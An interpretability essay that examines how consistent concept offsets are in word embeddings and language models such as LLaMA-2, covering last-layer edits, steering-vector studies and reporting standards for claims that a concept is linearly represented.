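With perfectly even noise, ten pairs could reveal two groups of five, because the eigenvalues would be 2.6, 2.6 and then 0.6. Real noise is more concentrated. If it filled only 39 dimensions, as concept vectors effectively do in the translation model described earlier, ten pairs sharing a single direction, with a shared fraction of 0.2, could produce a second eigenvalue of about 1.8. A second direction shared by three of the ten pairs, with a cosine of 0.4 between them, would also give 1.8, and so would two near-duplicate pairs with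 a cosine of 0.8. The spectrum can't distinguish these cases. With 40 pairs, the same noise would produce a second eigenvalue of about 3.2, well below the 8.6 in the two-group example.

Searching for blocks after seeing the cosines is especially risky with so few pairs. There are 126 ways to divide ten pairs into two groups of five, and the best of them will often look like a pattern by chance. The 11 male/female pairs available for LLaMA-2 can reveal a gross failure, such as five pairs at right angles to the other six. But a single large eigenvalue from those 11 pairs doesn't rule out further directions that only a few of them share.

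## Whether consistent offsets predict what the direction does in the model

If every offset lay exactly on one ray, the context vector's product with the common direction would settle every male/female choice the model makes. When an offset strays from the ray, its pair's log-odds have two parts, as shown earlier:

log [ P(second word | x) / P(first word | x) ] = α λ·g + λ·r

Here α is the offset's component along the concept direction g, and r is the residual perpendicular to g. The residual can make a prediction about a single pair wrong while barely affecting an edit or an average over many pairs.

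### Predicting a single pair

Take the four invented family and hero offsets again, with g = (1, 0, 0), in a context with the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0).

| Pair | Offset | α λ·g | λ·r | Log-odds | Chance of the female word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| father, mother | (3, 4, 0) | 1.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 97% |
| son, daughter | (3, −4, 0) | 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | 38% |
| uncle, aunt | (3, 0, 4) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 82% |
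| hero, heroine | (9, 0, −12) | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 | 99% |

The mean log-odds are 2.25, exactly what the common direction predicts, because the residual terms cancel in this context. Yet the model gives "son" a higher probability than "daughter". All four offsets have a cosine of 0.6 with g, so we can't use the angle to predict which pair will fail.

If context vectors vary equally in all directions around zero, a pair's log-odds have the wrong sign in a share of contexts equal to the angle between the pair's offset and g, divided by 180 degrees. The sign is wrong less often in contexts whose product with g is far from zero. The last column is for contexts where this product is two standard deviations above zero.

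| Shared fraction | Wrong sign, all contexts | Wrong sign, clearly female contexts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40% | 25% |
| 0.3 | 32% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 22% | 0.7% |
| 0.9 | 10% | almost never |

Real context vectors aren't centred on zero. "Heroine" is a rarer word than "hero", so a model may give "hero" the higher probability in many contexts that lean female. A fairer prediction is that a female context raises the log-odds of "heroine" over "hero" above their average across contexts.

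### Reading French and Spanish text

Park and colleagues tested whether a direction computed from word pairs can separate LLaMA-2's context vectors by language. They took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, each cut off before a word such as "musique" or "música". They then computed the dot product of each passage's context vector with the French⇒Spanish direction from their 35 word pairs. As they expected, the products were negative for French passages and positive for Spanish ones. The male⇒female direction did not separate the two languages.

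The word pairs therefore yield a working language detector, but this is not evidence that their offsets are parallel. Multiplying the context vector with the average offset gives

λ·(o₁ + … + o₃₅)/35 = (1/35) Σ log [ P(Spanish word i | x) / P(French word i | x) ].

Apart from a positive constant, the readout is the average log-odds of the 35 pairs. It will be positive in Spanish text as long as the model generally gives the Spanish words a higher probability there than their French translations, even if all 35 offsets are at right angles to each other. A test of the shared direction would leave out one pair, such as année/año, and use the other 34 to predict its log-odds across many passages.

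Park and colleagues point out that the average offset has an advantage over a classifier trained on the passages. If the French passages were mostly about men, the classifier could learn to use gender as a clue to the language. The average offset avoids this as long as the two words in each pair mean the same thing.

### Editing the context vector

To edit the model's output, Park and colleagues added t times C⁻¹g to the context vector, where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors and t is the strength of the edit, from 0 to 0.4. For a pair with offset o, this changes the log-odds by

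(t C⁻¹g)·o = t × (gᵀC⁻¹o).

The term in brackets is the offset's projection onto the concept direction under the inverse-covariance product, which their histograms plot for held-out pairs. The histograms therefore already show how much the edit changes each pair's log-odds, up to the factor t. For example, at t = 0.4, a pair with a projection of 10 gains 4 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 55.

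Park and colleagues had ChatGPT-4 write openings such as "Long live the" and kept 15 for which LLaMA-2's most likely next word was "king". The male⇒female edit raised the log-odds of "queen" against "king" but didn't change those of "King" against "king". The capitalisation edit raised the log-odds of "King" but didn't change those of "queen", and the French⇒Spanish edit changed neither.

The edit must shift the log-odds of queen against king by the same amount in every context, because the formula for the change does not include the context vector. Using 15 contexts therefore adds less evidence than it seems to. The lack of side effects is also weak evidence, because a direction unrelated to a random word pair would typically shift that pair's log-odds by only about 0.6 at full strength, which is hard to see on axes that run from −10 to 10.

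Park and colleagues also looked at which words in the whole vocabulary became most likely. After "Long live the", "Queen" overtook "king" at t = 0.1, and "queen" ranked first from 0.2 on. At 0.4 the five most likely words were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" ranked first only from 0.3. After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" never ranked above second. At full strength, "woman" ranked first there, and "female" and "her" were also in the top five.

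The success of "queen" may be partly circular. The paper gives only one example from its male⇒female list, actor/actress. If king/queen is also among the 11 pairs, the edit contains part of its own target. Even if the 11 offsets were unrelated, the projection of about 27 calculated earlier would raise each pair's log-odds by about 11. The rise of "her" and "female" is better evidence if those words weren't on the list.

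### Why edits tolerate scattered offsets

Offsets that are too scattered to predict single pairs can still work well for editing. In prediction, the context vector may point in any direction, so it can have a large component along the residual. We choose the vector when we edit, and a residual matters only through its component along that vector.

Suppose the shared fraction is 0.1, and we estimate the direction from 11 pairs. In whitened coordinates, a new offset of length 1 has an expected projection of 0.23 onto the estimated direction. If the noise is spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, it changes this projection by about 0.015, so practically every new pair has a positive projection. But with the same shared fraction, predictions for single pairs have the wrong sign in 40% of contexts.

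The edit is less reliable when the noise fills only a few dimensions. With 39 effective dimensions, as in the translation model described earlier, the noise in the projection would be about 0.15, and about 6% of new pairs would move the wrong way. The size of the effect can also vary between pairs. In the four-pair example, adding (0.25, 0, 0) to the context vector raises the log-odds of hero/heroine by 2.25 and those of the other pairs by 0.75, which is just enough to make "daughter" more likely than "son".

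### Steering at a middle layer

Steering usually edits activations at a middle layer, and the remaining layers process them before the model scores any words. The effect of a vector can therefore depend on the prompt, and the arithmetic of the last layer no longer guarantees that steering will work.

In contrastive activation addition, the standard method, researchers run the model on a question followed by the desired answer, then on the same question followed by the undesired one, and subtract the second activations at the answer token from the first. They average these differences over many questions and add the average to the activations on new questions. These are differences between contexts rather than word offsets, and they combine the behaviour with everything else that distinguishes the two answers.

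Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this method on 40 datasets with Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each question had two options, and they measured the score of the desired answer minus the score of the other. They added the steering vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured steerability as the slope of the resulting line. In many of the datasets with low or widely scattered slopes, the vector shifted scores away from the desired answer on almost half of the questions.

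Part of the problem was the answer format. Although Tan and colleagues randomised whether the desired answer was A or B, some datasets were still easier to steer towards one letter. For instance, steering worked better towards B on a dataset about accepting changes to one's goals, and towards A on one about self-awareness. In some datasets, the letter and the choice between "Yes" and "No" explained much of the variation in steerability between questions.

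According to the last-layer formula, adding a vector that affects only the letter changes the log-odds of A against B by the same amount for every question. If A is the desired answer to half the questions, the vector shifts the log-odds towards the desired answer on half of them and away from it on the other half. A vector with no information about the behaviour would therefore produce a failure rate near 50%.

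The answer letters can also hide a consistent direction. For example, each difference might be (1, 3) when the desired answer is A and (1, −3) when it is B, where the first coordinate represents the behaviour. With many questions split equally between A and B, the concentration score is only about 0.1, even though every difference has the same behaviour component and the average is exactly (1, 0). Computing the cosines separately for each letter would reveal this.

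How easy a behaviour was to steer depended more on the dataset than on the model. The rank correlation of steerability between the two models was 0.77. Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Steering with the original vectors still worked in many cases, but less well on average. The rank correlation between steerability with the original prompts and with the changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

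They consider this a stricter test of the linear representation hypothesis than steering on familiar prompts. Any smooth function is approximately linear for small enough changes, so success in one setting shows only that a direction works locally. If a behaviour has one direction throughout the model's activation space, the same vector should also work under other prompts. They suggest that when a behaviour hardly responded, the model may not represent it linearly, or may treat it as several separate behaviours.

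### Do similar differences steer better?

Braun and colleagues asked whether the geometry of the differences explains why some behaviours are easier to steer. For each of their 36 datasets, they computed a steering vector at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They recorded how far steering moved the score of the desired answer relative to the other answer, and for how many questions it moved that relative score the wrong way.

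In the six datasets that were easiest to steer, the individual differences were well aligned with their average. In the six hardest, they were more scattered, and some were at right angles to it. Across all 36 datasets, a higher mean cosine went with a larger average effect and fewer questions moving the wrong way. Braun reports in the thesis that both rank correlations were statistically significant, as was the correlation between mean cosine and the steerability ranking.

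Steering worked much better on the easy datasets than on the hard ones. In the six easiest, it raised the desired answer's relative score by an average of 2.1 to 3.2, depending on the prompt format, which multiplied the answer's odds by 8 to 23. It lowered the score on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions, again depending on the format. In the six hardest, it lowered the score on about half of the questions, and its average effect was negative in some formats.

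Datasets whose two sets of activations were more separated also had larger effects and fewer failures. Braun and colleagues measured separation by projecting the activations onto the line through the two averages and dividing the distance between the averages by the spread within each set. Separation was correlated with mean cosine, so the two shouldn't count as independent explanations.

Braun then tried directions from two classifiers. One of them, linear discriminant analysis, separated the activations completely even in a dataset that was hard to steer. But there were only 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions, and a flat boundary can almost always separate so few points, whatever their labels. Separation along the line through the averages, the direction in which the steering vector moves the activations, did predict steering.

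### Evidence from more recent models

The largest test on newer models is by Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety with six models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. They built steering vectors at various layers from half of each dataset and measured steerability on the other half. They then correlated steerability with the mean cosine between the pair differences and their average, and with a signal-to-noise ratio. The table gives the ordinary correlation, then the rank correlation.

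| Model | Mean cosine | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.70 / 0.69 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.78 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.74 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.81 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.65 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.82 / 0.81 | 0.81 / 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.63 / 0.64 | 0.69 / 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.75 / 0.68 |

Braun's finding for Llama 2 therefore holds more widely. The ordinary correlation for the mean cosine, across all the models, was still 0.65 after removing average differences between datasets and 0.68 after removing average differences between layers. However, each dataset appears once per layer, so the data points are far from independent.

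Bhattarai and Alhanai consider the signal-to-noise ratio the better predictor, but the rank correlations are slightly higher for the mean cosine in all six models. The two are closely related. In the notation used earlier for class shifts, the signal-to-noise ratio is S = D²/(V₁ + V₂), the squared distance between the group averages divided by the variation within the groups. If m is the share of that variation that partners have in common, then

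concentration score ≈ S / (S + 1 − m).

If m is similar across datasets, S and the concentration score rank them in the same order. S doesn't depend on which answer belongs to which question, yet it predicts steering about as well as the mean cosine does. Steering therefore seems to depend on how far apart the two groups are relative to their spread. The pairing adds little to the prediction, as expected, because re-pairing the activations doesn't change the steering vector.

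Some of the correlation may come from the length of the steering vectors. Scattered differences partly cancel when averaged, so less coherent behaviours get shorter vectors, and the same multiplier changes the activations less. On the personality datasets, Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested the squared length of the average as a predictor by itself, and the signal-to-noise ratio was a better predictor in every model except Qwen 3 4B. Length also can't easily explain why coherent behaviours have fewer questions where steering moves the answer the wrong way, because a longer vector makes a small effect larger without changing its sign.

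Bhattarai and Alhanai propose that scattered differences lead to a poor estimate of the true direction. They tested this on artificial activations with a known true direction. Across 6,000 runs with 400 pairs each, the mean cosine had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how well the average difference recovered that direction. The signal-plus-noise model predicts this relationship when the number of pairs is fixed. But poor estimation probably doesn't explain the failures in real models, because 250 pairs are enough for a stable average even in Braun's hardest datasets, and adding that average still has little effect.

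Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no such relationship. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, manipulation and imitating Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score the model's written answers. The separation between a behaviour's positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.05 with its average score (p = 0.76).

This contradicts the other studies less directly than it seems to. Bas and Novak measured the size of a difference, not whether differences point the same way. Parts of their description also suggest that they compared behaviour scores for the examples instead of activations. They used the final score as their outcome, and that score can be high for a behaviour that the model shows without steering.

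The study found effects that a multiple-choice test can miss. As the steering strength increased, the behaviour score rose and then fell, while the answers became less relevant and less fluent. Steering matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 out of 100), but it did much worse at imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Imitating Marie Curie takes biographical knowledge as well as a change of tone, and adding one vector may not make the model use that knowledge.

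### Where coherence and effect come apart

The clearest case is Braun's comparison of seven prompt formats. With prompts that contained an instruction and no prefilled answer, the average difference settled quickly. Under the signal-plus-noise model, that speed implies a shared fraction of about 0.5 or more for most behaviours, at least twice that of the original format. Yet no format steered consistently better than the others. Braun cautions that all the test questions used the original format, which may have favoured vectors from that format.

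The vectors from different formats had similar average effects even though some were almost at right angles to each other. For many pairs of formats, the same behaviours also tended to be easy to steer, with correlations above 0.8. The correlations were much lower across individual questions, and the vectors from prompts with five worked examples had negative rank correlations with those from many other formats. Two vectors can therefore be equally effective on average while helping with different questions.

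A roughly linear effect would explain why different vectors can have similar effects. Suppose the log-odds of the desired answer depend on the activations through their dot product with a vector b. Any two steering vectors with the same dot product with b then have the same effect. For example, two vectors of length 1 that each have a component of 0.3 along b and are otherwise unrelated have the same effect, but their cosine is only 0.09. The part that a set of differences has in common may also be mostly at right angles to b. The differences are then coherent, but a steering vector made from them has little effect.

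Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that successful steering can't identify a unique direction. If some changes at a middle layer have no effect on the output, adding any of them to a steering vector doesn't alter what it does. They tested five traits, such as formality and politeness, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding a random perpendicular vector to the steering vector usually made a negligible difference to the trait scores.

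The argument does not apply to the last layer. Whitening requires the unembedding vectors to vary in every direction, and if they do, any change to the context vector alters the log-odds of some pair of words. The argument is more plausible at a middle layer, but the random vectors are weak evidence for it. In thousands of dimensions, a random vector has almost no component along b, so the results are compatible with only a few directions affecting the trait.

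Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared two ways of computing a steering vector, the mean difference and the first principal component of the activations. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, while the differences in trait scores were at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. Directions that have no effect on the model cannot explain the similar scores for sentiment in Llama, where the cosine was −0.54. If everything perpendicular to the mean difference had no effect, the principal component would push sentiment the opposite way. Either its perpendicular part did affect sentiment, or neither vector had much effect at the strength tested. Braun's prompt formats are better evidence that different vectors can steer equally well, because they had a positive average effect compared with no steering.

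### Which uses need coherent offsets

| Use of the direction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Detecting whether a text is in French or Spanish | A good average over the pairs |
| Making female words more likely with a last-layer edit | A positive held-out projection for each pair |
| Making them more likely by the same factor | Similar projections for all pairs |
| Predicting "queen" against "king" in one passage | High coherence, or contexts that vary little along the residual |
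| Steering individual questions at a middle layer | Tests on new questions and prompt formats |

An accurate average offset is enough when the result is also an average over many words or texts. Collecting more pairs helps with these uses, even if the new offsets are as scattered as the old ones. Once the direction is well estimated, more pairs do little to improve predictions of the log-odds of "queen" against "king", because the remaining error comes from that pair's own residual. It is better to use the pair's own offset, which gives the log-odds exactly.

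For steering at a middle layer, the mean cosine of the differences is most useful for choosing between behaviours. A researcher who has computed differences for 36 behaviours can expect those with a high mean cosine to respond better to steering, and can identify them before generating any steered text. The mean cosine is a poor guide for choosing between prompt formats for the same behaviour, because an instruction repeated in every prompt can raise it without improving the steering.

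## How much consistency is enough

A concentration score of 0.295 is good evidence for some claims about a concept and useless for others. Fournier and colleagues, who measured that score for inflections in word2vec, ask "How similar is similar enough?" and answer by comparing true pairs with shuffled ones. Their standard suits a claim about the pairing. A claim that male and female words differ on average requires less consistency, while a claim that only one direction separates them requires much more. Choosing a standard therefore means deciding what to claim, and researchers need to defend that choice.

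### Five claims

People who call a concept "a direction" may mean any of these, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Common component: the offsets partly agree | A concentration score clearly above zero and above the scores of sign-flipped offsets | Cosines with an average that includes the tested pair |
| Correct pairing: true partners give more parallel offsets than wrong ones | A higher score than shuffled pairs, with both scores stated | A higher score than random word pairs |
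| Unseen pairs: the direction fits pairs outside the estimate, including new kinds | Leave-one-out cosines, then cosines with whole kinds of word left out | Leaving out one pair while its near-duplicates stay in |
| Single direction: the offsets share nothing else | A second eigenvalue no larger than simulated one-direction offsets produce | A large first eigenvalue |
| Exact ray: the offsets differ only in length | A cosine of 1 between every two offsets | Anything less |

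A set of offsets can meet a stronger standard of consistency without meeting every weaker one. Offsets that point in exactly the same direction have a common component, fit unseen pairs and share no second direction, but shuffling which words are paired may not make them any less consistent. For example, if all male words sat at one point and all female words at another, the offsets would be perfectly parallel however the words were paired.

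Park and colleagues define a concept's direction by the strongest claim, that offsets lie on one exact ray, but they test a much weaker claim near the top of the table. Since real offsets only approximate the definition, Park and colleagues expect the offset from king to queen to align with the male⇒female direction more closely than the differences between random word pairs do. They conclude that a concept's offsets point in a common direction "up to some noise", without saying how much noise would be too much. Most of the disagreement about whether a concept "is linear" comes from the wide gap between the definition, which no real word list meets, and the test, which two unrelated groups of words can pass.

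### Why significance is too weak

Fifty random offsets in 4,096 dimensions have 1,225 pairwise cosines, each with a standard deviation of 0.016. Their mean has a standard deviation of 0.016/√1,225, or about 0.0004. A concentration score of 0.002 would therefore be statistically significant, at more than four standard deviations above zero.

With 50 offsets, an average pairwise cosine of 0.002 would be statistically significant but negligible. It corresponds to an angle of 89.9 degrees, and only 0.2% of a typical offset's squared length would lie along the common direction. Predicting each offset from the average of the other 49 would give a squared error 1.8% larger than predicting no change. Collecting more offsets would make even smaller values significant, because the standard deviation of the average cosine is inversely proportional to the number of offsets. With 500 offsets, an average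 cosine of just 0.0002 would be significant.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh, 2026) tested 46 image models on ten changes, such as from two to three, clean to dirty, or dog to horse. Each change appeared in several kinds of image. For "two to three", these included handwritten digits, raised fingers, dot patterns and rendered spheres. The paper reports the mean leave-one-out cosine within each kind, and the mean cosine between the direction from one kind and the differences in another.

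Of 2,530 tests within one kind of image, 99.1% were significant, compared with 52.2% of 13,984 tests between kinds. Nearly every model passes the within-kind test for every concept, so we can learn little about any of them from a pass. About half of the directions that passed it did not detectably carry over to a new kind of image. The rate varied a lot between concepts. The dog-to-horse direction carried over in 99.3% of tests and the dry-to-wet direction in 18.3%.

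Even when results between kinds were significant, the cosines were often tiny. In a model trained on labelled images, four of the twelve results for "two to three" were significant, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.05. In CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, all twelve were significant, so Sonthalia and colleagues give this concept the lowest possible fragmentation score, 0. Yet CLIP's cosines ranged from 0.08 to 0.29 between kinds, compared with 0.51 to 0.74 within kinds. The score also depends on sample size, because the same small cosines would be significant more often with more images.

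The sizes of the cosines were more informative than the number of significant results within kinds, since almost all of those results were significant. For every concept, models with higher cosines within kinds also tended to have higher cosines between kinds, with rank correlations from 0.38 to 0.89.

These experiments can't support a claim about correct pairing. Photographs have no true partners, so Sonthalia and colleagues matched images from the two sides to minimize the total distance between partners. A class shift alone would be enough to beat their baseline, which used randomly drawn pairs of images.

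### A fixed cutoff

A cutoff on the cosine avoids the problem with sample size. It also makes studies easy to compare and is hard to change once the results are known. These advantages matter because similar values have counted as success in one paper and failure in another.

The same concentration score can mean different things for different relation types and embedding models. If any relation scoring above 0.2 counted as one direction, word2vec's true derivational pairs would fail with 0.156, while its deliberately mismatched encyclopedic pairs would pass with 0.260. A cutoff of 0.3 would accept GloVe's inflections (0.345) and reject word2vec's (0.295), although their pairing consistency is almost the same.

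Changing the inner product can also move offsets across a cutoff. In the earlier example, the cosine between the same two offsets was 0.6, 0 and 0.98 in three versions of a model with identical predictions. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If representations count as the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates, exact parallelism is the only degree of alignment that doesn't depend on the coordinates. If they count as the same only under rotations, cosines don't change and a cutoff has a fixed meaning, but we then need a reason to treat two models with identical predictions as different.

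The choice of pairs and the amount of averaging can each change the cosine by about 0.5. Two pairs that share a word can have a cosine of 0.5 for that reason alone, and averaging 15 noisy trials can raise a cosine from 0.1 to 0.63. A cutoff is therefore reasonable within a single protocol, such as when comparing the layers of one model on one word list, but there is no good argument for a universal cutoff.

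### Standards that fit the claim

One alternative is to compare the observed alignment with the highest value the measurements' reliability allows. If two directions are estimated from sampled texts and each has a split-half reliability of 0.70, an observed cosine of 0.56 suggests a true cosine of about 0.56/0.70 = 0.80. This correction is reasonable for activations but becomes unstable when reliability is low.

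Correcting for measurement noise doesn't raise the shared fraction for unembedding offsets. The language model stores those vectors as fixed numbers, so measuring queen minus king a second time gives exactly the same result. The ceiling is therefore 1, and a shared fraction of 0.3 stays at 0.3 after the correction. The noise term in the signal-plus-noise model represents real differences between pairs, which affect whether the language model predicts "king" or "queen".

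The margin over shuffled pairs is the right measure for claims about pairing. In word2vec, it is 0.184 for inflections, 0.068 for derivation, 0.028 for encyclopedic relations and 0.016 for lexicographic ones. Expressing the margin as a percentage of the original score would be misleading, because shuffling removes about half of the lexicographic score and only 44% of the derivational one, even though the lexicographic offsets were nearly at right angles to one another before shuffling.

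The standard with the best justification is the error that a stated use can tolerate. Take the use of predicting which word of a pair the model prefers. Under the earlier assumption that context vectors vary equally in all directions around zero, each tolerance implies a minimum shared fraction:

| Tolerated wrong predictions | Shared fraction needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.35 |
| 20% | 0.65 |
| 10% | 0.90 |
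| 5% | 0.98 |

Offsets like word2vec's inflections, with a shared fraction of about 0.3, would fall short of even the loosest of these thresholds. But a last-layer edit can move nearly every new pair in the right direction with a shared fraction of 0.1, provided the noise is spread over many dimensions. Both conclusions are correct because they concern different uses.

A researcher who has already seen the offsets can meet this standard by picking a use that the offsets happen to satisfy, so researchers have to choose the use and the tolerance beforehand. Those who only want to describe the geometry would do better to report the shared fraction next to the shuffled score, without judging whether the offsets are consistent enough.

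### What a testable claim has to name

Lee and colleagues reach a similar position from the philosophy of science. Most papers, they argue, rely on a weak version of the hypothesis, that some features are directions. No counterexample can refute it, because its defenders can always reply that the feature in question wasn't one of the "some". Their remedy is a definition that applies to one feature at a time. It fixes the model, the location within it, the data, and the feature, which includes a rule for labelling inputs, a measure of error and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented if some matrix W and constant vector b satisfy

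average error of (W·emb(x) + b) as a prediction of label(x) ≤ ε,

where emb(x) is the model's vector for input x at that location and the average runs over the data.

In their scheme, the claim that the model uses the representation is a separate one that requires evidence beyond a successful linear readout. A researcher has to change the representation in a specified way and observe the corresponding change in the output.

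Details about the data and the definition of the feature are necessary because both can change the result substantially. GloVe vectors reportedly scored 75% on one set of analogy questions but less than 30% on another, BATS. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear readouts distinguished black pieces from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99% when the readouts instead classified pieces as belonging to the current player or the opponent.

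Lee and colleagues also explain why rejecting a null hypothesis doesn't establish linearity. A significance test must assume what the vectors would look like without linear representations, and there are many possibilities. Showing that vectors don't follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, for instance, doesn't rule out any other nonlinear arrangement. They add that such tests depend on assumptions about how the data arose, which may not hold beyond one dataset. The objection is weaker against tests that use shuffled pairs, because the null hypothesis is concrete and rejecting it supports the specific claim that the pairing matters, but it still applies fully when someone takes that rejection as proof of a single direction.

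Their definition needs adapting before it can be applied to offsets. A linear readout can succeed because of a class shift, or even when the offsets are at right angles to each other, as the French–Spanish detector showed. The definition also doesn't depend on an inner product, because W can absorb any invertible change of coordinates, so claims about cosines need a stated inner product. Finally, the definition requires a tolerance but doesn't specify its value.

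A claim of this kind about male/female might be that, for each held-out pair in LLaMA-2-7B, a direction estimated from the unembedding vectors of the other pairs predicts, in at least 80% of a given set of Wikipedia passages, whether the log-odds of the female word are above or below their average. If this claim were false, anyone with the model could show it in an afternoon.

### A theory of why offsets should be parallel

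The amount of evidence needed also depends on how plausible the claim was beforehand. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) gives a mathematical reason to expect parallel offsets. It studies a simplified language in which every combination of yes/no concepts has its own token. A context settles some of the concepts and leaves the others open, and the model learns token probabilities with the usual softmax.

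Their first theorem concerns contexts that leave a concept such as gender open. It assumes the model has learned the same log-odds of male against female in all of them, whatever the other concepts are. Every gender offset then has the same dot product with every one of these context vectors, so all the offsets have the same projection onto the space those vectors span. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent and the model has learned their probabilities correctly.

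The theorem doesn't cover any part of the offsets that lies outside that space, and contexts that reveal the gender may depend on that part. If male and female are equally likely, the log-odds and the shared projection are both zero, so the offsets are "parallel" only trivially.

Real concepts also depend on each other. For dependent concepts, Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker result under a similar assumption about the log-odds. The projected offsets for a concept lie in a subspace with at most 2ᵏ dimensions, where k is the number of other concepts directly linked to it. The offsets for a gender concept linked to three others could span up to eight dimensions, so the result doesn't guarantee a single direction.

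The main theorems are about gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. When the context makes clear that the next word is female, "king" should have a probability near zero compared with "queen", and the reverse holds in a clearly male context. Learning this amounts to finding an offset that separates the two context vectors, and gradient descent on the simplified loss converges to the direction that separates them by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the two contexts, which are the same for every gender pair, so the cosine between any two offsets approaches 1 as training continues.

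The proof assumes fixed context vectors, an exponential loss that replaces part of the real one, and unlimited training. A second version trains the context vectors too, but it requires all the vectors to start at right angles to each other, with the offsets all sharing one length and the contexts all sharing one length. For real models, the most important assumption is that all pairs share the same two contexts. A model learns "queen" mostly from text about monarchs and "waitress" mostly from text about restaurants. The widest-margin directions for those two sets of contexts may differ, and the theorem doesn't establish by how much.

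In simulations by Jiang and colleagues with three to seven concepts, the mean cosine between offsets ranged from 0.97 to 0.997. They then left out some contexts and some combinations of concepts, as happens in real languages. The mean fell to 0.95 with ten concepts and 0.90 with twelve. The matching differences between context vectors were less parallel, with mean cosines of 0.78 and 0.55.

Jiang and colleagues found only weak alignment in LLaMA-2. They took pairs of sentences that differ in a word or two, such as "The man can't lift his son because he is so weak" and the same sentence ending in "heavy", and compared the difference between the two context vectors with the offset between the two words. The mean cosine was 0.042 for matching differences and 0.011 for non-matching ones, and the highest matching value was 0.161. They say this partial alignment serves to "strongly validate" the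 theory. The difference between the means is in the predicted direction, but a cosine of 0.042 is an angle of 87.6 degrees, and the theory's limit is 0 degrees. Jiang and colleagues suggest that natural language is more complex than their simulations and that abstract concepts may not fit in one dimension.

This comparison was between contexts and words, so its result isn't comparable to the 0.295 for word offsets in word2vec. In LLaMA-2, Jiang and colleagues report "nontrivial alignment" between offsets of the same concept and near-right angles between different concepts. The theory makes a common component unsurprising, so moderate evidence should be enough to accept one. But it gives no cutoff for real models and little reason to expect their offsets to lie exactly along one ray.

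### Three relations against the five claims

| Claim | Inflection | Country/capital | Thing/part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common component | Yes, 0.295 in word2vec | Yes, 0.198 for encyclopedic relations | Not across the whole list in LLaMA-2 |
| Correct pairing | Yes, 0.111 after shuffling | Barely, 0.170 after shuffling | Untested |
| Unseen pairs | Single pairs yes, new kinds untested | Single pairs yes, but a class shift would pass | No, directions differ between kinds |
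| Single direction | Untested | Untested | No, several narrow ones |
| Exact ray | No | No | No |

The evidence for a shared direction is strongest for inflection. In word2vec, inflection offsets share a direction that depends on how the words are paired and accounts for roughly 30% of the offsets' squared length. A good next test would estimate the plural direction from regular nouns such as album/albums and apply it to mouse/mice, where the plural lacks the regular -s ending.

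Whether country/capital is consistent enough depends on the standard. Lee and colleagues list it among the linear representations found in LLaMA-2, based on Park and colleagues' results. Those results support a displacement from countries to capitals. The shuffled scores don't settle whether the model encodes which capital belongs to which country, because they are averages over all encyclopedic relations, including animal sounds, and capitals alone might score higher or lower.

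The survey reports that no linear representation was observed for thing/part. But hardly any of the listed pairs were counterfactual, so the later finding that different kinds of part have separate directions is better evidence against a single part–whole direction than the survey's result.

Some of these verdicts also come from old word vectors and others from a 2023 language model. Nobody seems to have tested one relation in one current model against all five rows.

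### A reporting checklist

How researchers obtain the vectors can matter as much as which score they compute. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* describes a direction for "abelian group", a mathematical structure in which the order of an operation makes no difference. Texts about S₃, which isn't abelian, scored higher along it than texts about the integers, which are. A direction computed from questions about membership was also a difference between two averages, but it separated members from non-members much better, with areas under the curve of 0.82 to 0.89 on the questions. A report on a concept direction should therefore include:

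- the claim in one sentence, with its intended use and a tolerance chosen before measuring
- the model, the layer or table of vectors, and the token position
- the full list of pairs, with repeated words marked and the number lost to tokenisation
- the inner product, and the scores under at least one other
- the concentration score, the number of pairs, and the score after shuffling
- leave-one-out cosines, both for single pairs and for whole kinds of word
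- the first two eigenvalues, beside those of simulated offsets with one shared direction
- the error rate on new contexts, if the claim is about what the model does
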